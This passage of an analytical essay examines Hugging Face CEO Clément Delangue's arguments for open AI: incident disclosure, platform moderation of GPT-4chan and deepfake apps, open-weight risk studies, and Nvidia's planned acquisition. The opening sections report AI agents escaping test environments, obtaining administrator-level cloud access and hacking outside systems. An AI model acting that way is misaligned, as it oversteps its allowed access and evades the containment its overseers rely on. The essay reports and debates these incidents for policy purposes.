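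The weeks after the attack showed why this would help. Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the agents did from logs they had left on an outside computing service. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for OpenAI to explain how its models had escaped. The traces would be as informative for closed models as for open ones, so people who disagree with Delangue about publishing weights can still support him on this.

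Publishing the full record of a successful attack can show others how to carry out the next one. Altman asked the Security Council for a fast but more restricted system for reporting incidents, with secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about weaknesses and threats. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident. Developers could preserve most of what Delangue wants by sending the complete traces to investigators immediately and publishing them after the victims have repaired their systems.

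A duty to disclose attacks would also come too late in some cases. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, and that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud. If companies had to report near misses inside their own systems, as airlines do, outsiders might hear of such problems before anyone else was harmed.

On CBS, Delangue also demanded that cyberattacks by agents "stay illegal" and that the companies creating the agents be accountable for them. Otherwise, he said, everyone could face constant attacks. But the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the July intrusion. That is a good reason for the new law he called for in Miami, which would give developers a strong incentive to contain their agents. It would apply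 equally to anyone who failed to contain an open-weight agent, so it isn't designed to suit his company.

Regulators in Europe may act sooner. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, including this kind of testing, which would mean the Act doesn't cover the stage at which OpenAI lost track of its models.

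## What Hugging Face's own conduct shows

Delangue wants AI developers to answer for what their agents do. His own company decides what people may publish on the Hub, and its record is evidence on two of his claims: that people can share AI openly without making it unsafe, and that sharing it spreads power.

### What the platform allows

Anyone with a free account can upload a model without asking permission. Hugging Face's content policy forbids, among other things, sexual content created "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. A developer can also "gate" a model, so that people have to give their contact details, and sometimes wait for approval, before they download it. When users report something harmful, the company can restrict access or take it down. Most of these checks come after publication, and gating is normally up to the developer, who may see no reason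 for it.

In June 2022, Hugging Face had to decide whether to keep hosting GPT-4chan, an open model trained on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racism. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained the model, let bots running it post on the board about 30,000 times, and uploaded it to the Hub. Hugging Face at first left the model available for download but switched off the feature for trying it in a browser. Delangue called the experiment inappropriate and said the company would have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. Within days, Hugging Face blocked downloads as well.

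The company reached a reasonable decision, but the model had already been online for a few days. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies remained available on other sites.

### The deepfake findings

In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that the Hub was hosting more than 5,000 image models made to imitate real people. Users had moved them there after another site, Civitai, banned them. On 28 July 2026, WIRED published an investigation into sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face, drawing on research by the watchdog group AI Forensics.

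AI Forensics studied Spaces, the part of the site where people can run AI apps in a web browser without a powerful computer or technical skill. It tried nine highly ranked image-editing apps on a picture of a clothed woman, and seven undressed her in response to a six-word request. The researchers then reviewed nearly 500 apps. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded.

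The researchers set up their own apps, without advertising them as sexual, to find out what people wanted from such tools. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and more than 80% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, nearly always a woman. Almost 7% of the sexual requests, or about one in twenty of all requests, involved a minor.

Two days after the article appeared, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue as the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. She signed the letter alone and copied in the committee's Republican leaders. She asked what review an app went through before the public could use it, how many apps could make such images, and how many the company had removed (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked whether the company, the app's operator or the model's developer was responsible for preventing misuse, and how a victim could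 report an image. She gave Delangue until 20 August to reply.

Hugging Face had already acknowledged to WIRED that there was a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform wasn't technically possible, and Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried.

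The technical point has some merit, because each app is a separate program written by an outside developer and there is no single point where every request can be filtered. But Hugging Face could require safeguards only in image-editing apps, starting with the highest-ranked ones. A small watchdog group managed to check several hundred of these apps.

These findings are more damaging to Delangue's safety argument than GPT-4chan was, because the apps were running on Hugging Face's own site, where the company could switch them off. The usual excuse for open models, that nobody can control a file once it is on someone else's computer, does not apply. In 2023 Delangue had told Congress that documentation, restricted access, licences and help from the community would keep openness ethical. Rules against this material existed, but hardly anyone was enforcing them on the company's own site, where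 enforcement was easiest.

Closed models don't guarantee better behaviour. In January 2026 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children before xAI restricted it. In both cases the company running the service could limit the harm but was slow to do so. The findings are therefore stronger evidence of poor moderation at Hugging Face than of a flaw in open weights. They also don't show how the company would treat a model that could help build a biological weapon, which it might watch much more closely. Still, Hugging Face shouldn't be the only safeguard against a rare abuse, because it missed a common and predictable one for so long.

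### Models that nobody can recall

Even perfect moderation by Hugging Face would not remove the main objection to open weights, which is that nobody can recall a published model or keep its guardrails in place. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer and correct a fault for everyone at once. Some users do get around the guardrails on closed models, but the developer has a chance to respond.

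When Delangue announced the sale of Hugging Face in September 2026, he said that closed models can't provide an effective defense and that giving everyone the weights would let defenders far outnumber attackers, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese report *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026).

Delangue's reply is a good one for software security, where one programmer's fix can protect everybody, but a poor one for harms that one person can do alone and nobody else can repair. If a woman's colleague makes a fake nude picture of her, the other users of the same model can't protect her, however many there are and even if they are all decent people.

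How much danger an open model adds depends on what people could already do without it. OpenAI researchers tried to measure this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 alongside the company's open-weight model gpt-oss. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming a determined attacker would do the same. Even then, it generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" threshold for danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art.

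This supports Delangue, because it suggests that a company can publish a strong model without giving attackers much they didn't already have, and can check this before release. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model, but it tested a worst-case version rather than the one it would have liked people to use.

The result doesn't carry over to later models, though. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese developers had released open systems, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, that rivalled leading American models on benchmarks, so a weak closed model from 2025 is no longer a useful comparison. Comparing each release only to earlier open models is also a problem, because each may add only a little, yet after ten releases the total may be large even though no single release looked dangerous. Somebody would also have to set a fixed limit and test models against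 it before publication.

### Whose models do people download?

Delangue's claim that openness spreads power has better support. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the Hub over the year to August 2026. Developers have alternatives to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and many are using them.

Downloads are a rough measure, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times. Hugging Face reported in the spring of 2026 that the 200 most popular of the millions of models on its site received about half of all downloads. Far more people can use and adapt models than can make the most popular ones. But someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its developer stops publishing.

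Delangue has spoken openly about one drawback of relying on Chinese models. In late 2024, he said on a French podcast that a chatbot built on a Chinese model wouldn't answer a question about Tiananmen the way a French or American system would. He added that if China became by far the strongest country in AI, it could spread cultural values that the West might not want.

He welcomed the models anyway. He attributed China's rapid progress to its embrace of open source, and thought it important that many countries share in AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he pointed out that developers had made more than 500 new versions of it within days. In July 2026 his staff used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to investigate OpenAI's intrusion.

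Open weights also give people some protection against censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had altered to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this if R1 had been closed. But the same freedom to change an open model also lets people remove its guardrails. If Delangue counts protection against censorship as an advantage of open models, he should count the removal of guardrails as a disadvantage.

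### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Delangue had approached him.

Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a much smaller deal with Nvidia the year before. Nvidia offered to invest $500 million at a $7 billion valuation, which would have made it the largest minority shareholder, and the founders refused to keep the platform independent. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) attributed this account to the Financial Times. Delangue did not confirm the offer and said that reports about the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality". If the account is right, the founders sold Nvidia the entire company after refusing to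 sell it a small stake.

He explains that "this summer the planets aligned". He had become convinced that Nvidia was the right home for the company and thought its support would help the platform grow from 18 million users to 100 million. According to 虎嗅网, Huang said that he would have preferred Hugging Face to remain independent, but that there were other bidders. A sale to a company promoting its own closed models might well have been worse for the Hub.

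Delangue also denied that the sale concentrates power. He told reporters that companies selling closed models now hold most of it, and that Nvidia's backing would allow "some healthy competition", according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. This is plausible for models but much less so for chips, where Nvidia is already dominant and would own the main place people find software to run on them.

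Nvidia's Huang has promised that the Hub will keep supporting open models from every developer and keep working with competing chips and cloud services, so nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it.

The promise about models is easier to believe, because Nvidia makes money by keeping it. One portfolio manager estimates in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven large customers. Several of them are developing their own chips. If good models are cheap and plentiful, more businesses will want chips to run them on, and Nvidia will depend less on those seven customers.

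Nvidia does, however, have an interest in putting rival chips at a disadvantage. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, argued that the company had a reason to stay neutral because the platform can grow only if developers trust it. That should keep Nvidia from banning rival hardware outright, but subtler favouritism could be much harder to see. Eric Hartford, who created an open model called Dolphin, told Forlini that Hugging Face's Transformers library, the free software many developers use to run new models, is "the gatekeeper for model releases". If Hugging Face's staff got each new model working on Nvidia's chips first and on a competitor's a month later, Nvidia could keep every promise Huang made and still gain an advantage. Nvidia would also learn which models and datasets were becoming popular before its competitors did, an analyst at the research firm Forrester told Axios.

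The technology site The Register called on regulators to block the purchase, comparing it to letting a carmaker buy the main fuel distributor and the main system for training mechanics. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Regulators could help Delangue by making Huang's promises binding as a condition of approval. Huang made them in a blog post, and a later chief executive could abandon them.

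A later chief executive became a real prospect on 12 November, when Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned. There had been reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Some investors worried that Nvidia would support other AI companies less without him, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Delangue responded by restating his commitment to open-source AI, as Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported.

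The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, eleven days after his exit. It said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk, although Nvidia said its investigation would continue. The purchase had still not closed on 4 December. Nvidia was aiming to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators agreed, and Delangue said the leadership changes hadn't derailed the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

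The episode changed little about the deal, but it showed how much the promises depend on Delangue. He intends to stay and run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", as he put it in an interview quoted in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026). But he will have a boss who needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips to China. If Washington ever wanted Chinese models off the Hub, Nvidia would have more to lose by refusing than Hugging Face has now.

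### His own interest in openness

Delangue stands to gain a great deal if people believe that open models are safe. The sale to Nvidia would pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion in equity to keep its employees. Stanciuc (2026) calculated in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the total is about 86 times the company's annual revenue. A price that high depends less on present earnings than on the Hub becoming much bigger, which a strict law against publishing weights could prevent. Delangue and Huang have both signed a letter urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them.

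Delangue's commercial interest should be judged by the same standard as the closed companies' interest in doom marketing. He has a business reason to say extinction risk is near zero whether or not that is true, so his saying it is hardly evidence either way.

People's statements deserve more weight when they go against their interests. Delangue warned about censorship in Chinese models even though they bring his platform a large share of its traffic, and he admitted to Congress that open systems can attract malicious actors. Hugging Face also reportedly refused $500 million from Nvidia, which is some evidence that he meant what he said about independence, since the company could have used the money. The later sale is harder to interpret. He might have agreed to it because he had stopped caring about concentration, or because he thought Nvidia was the best available counterweight to OpenAI.

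The two commercial biases can do different kinds of damage. If closed companies exaggerate the danger and governments believe them, small developers may lose years of useful work and the largest companies may gain power that is hard to take back, though governments could repeal the laws they passed. If Delangue understates the danger and a developer publishes a model it shouldn't have, governments can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
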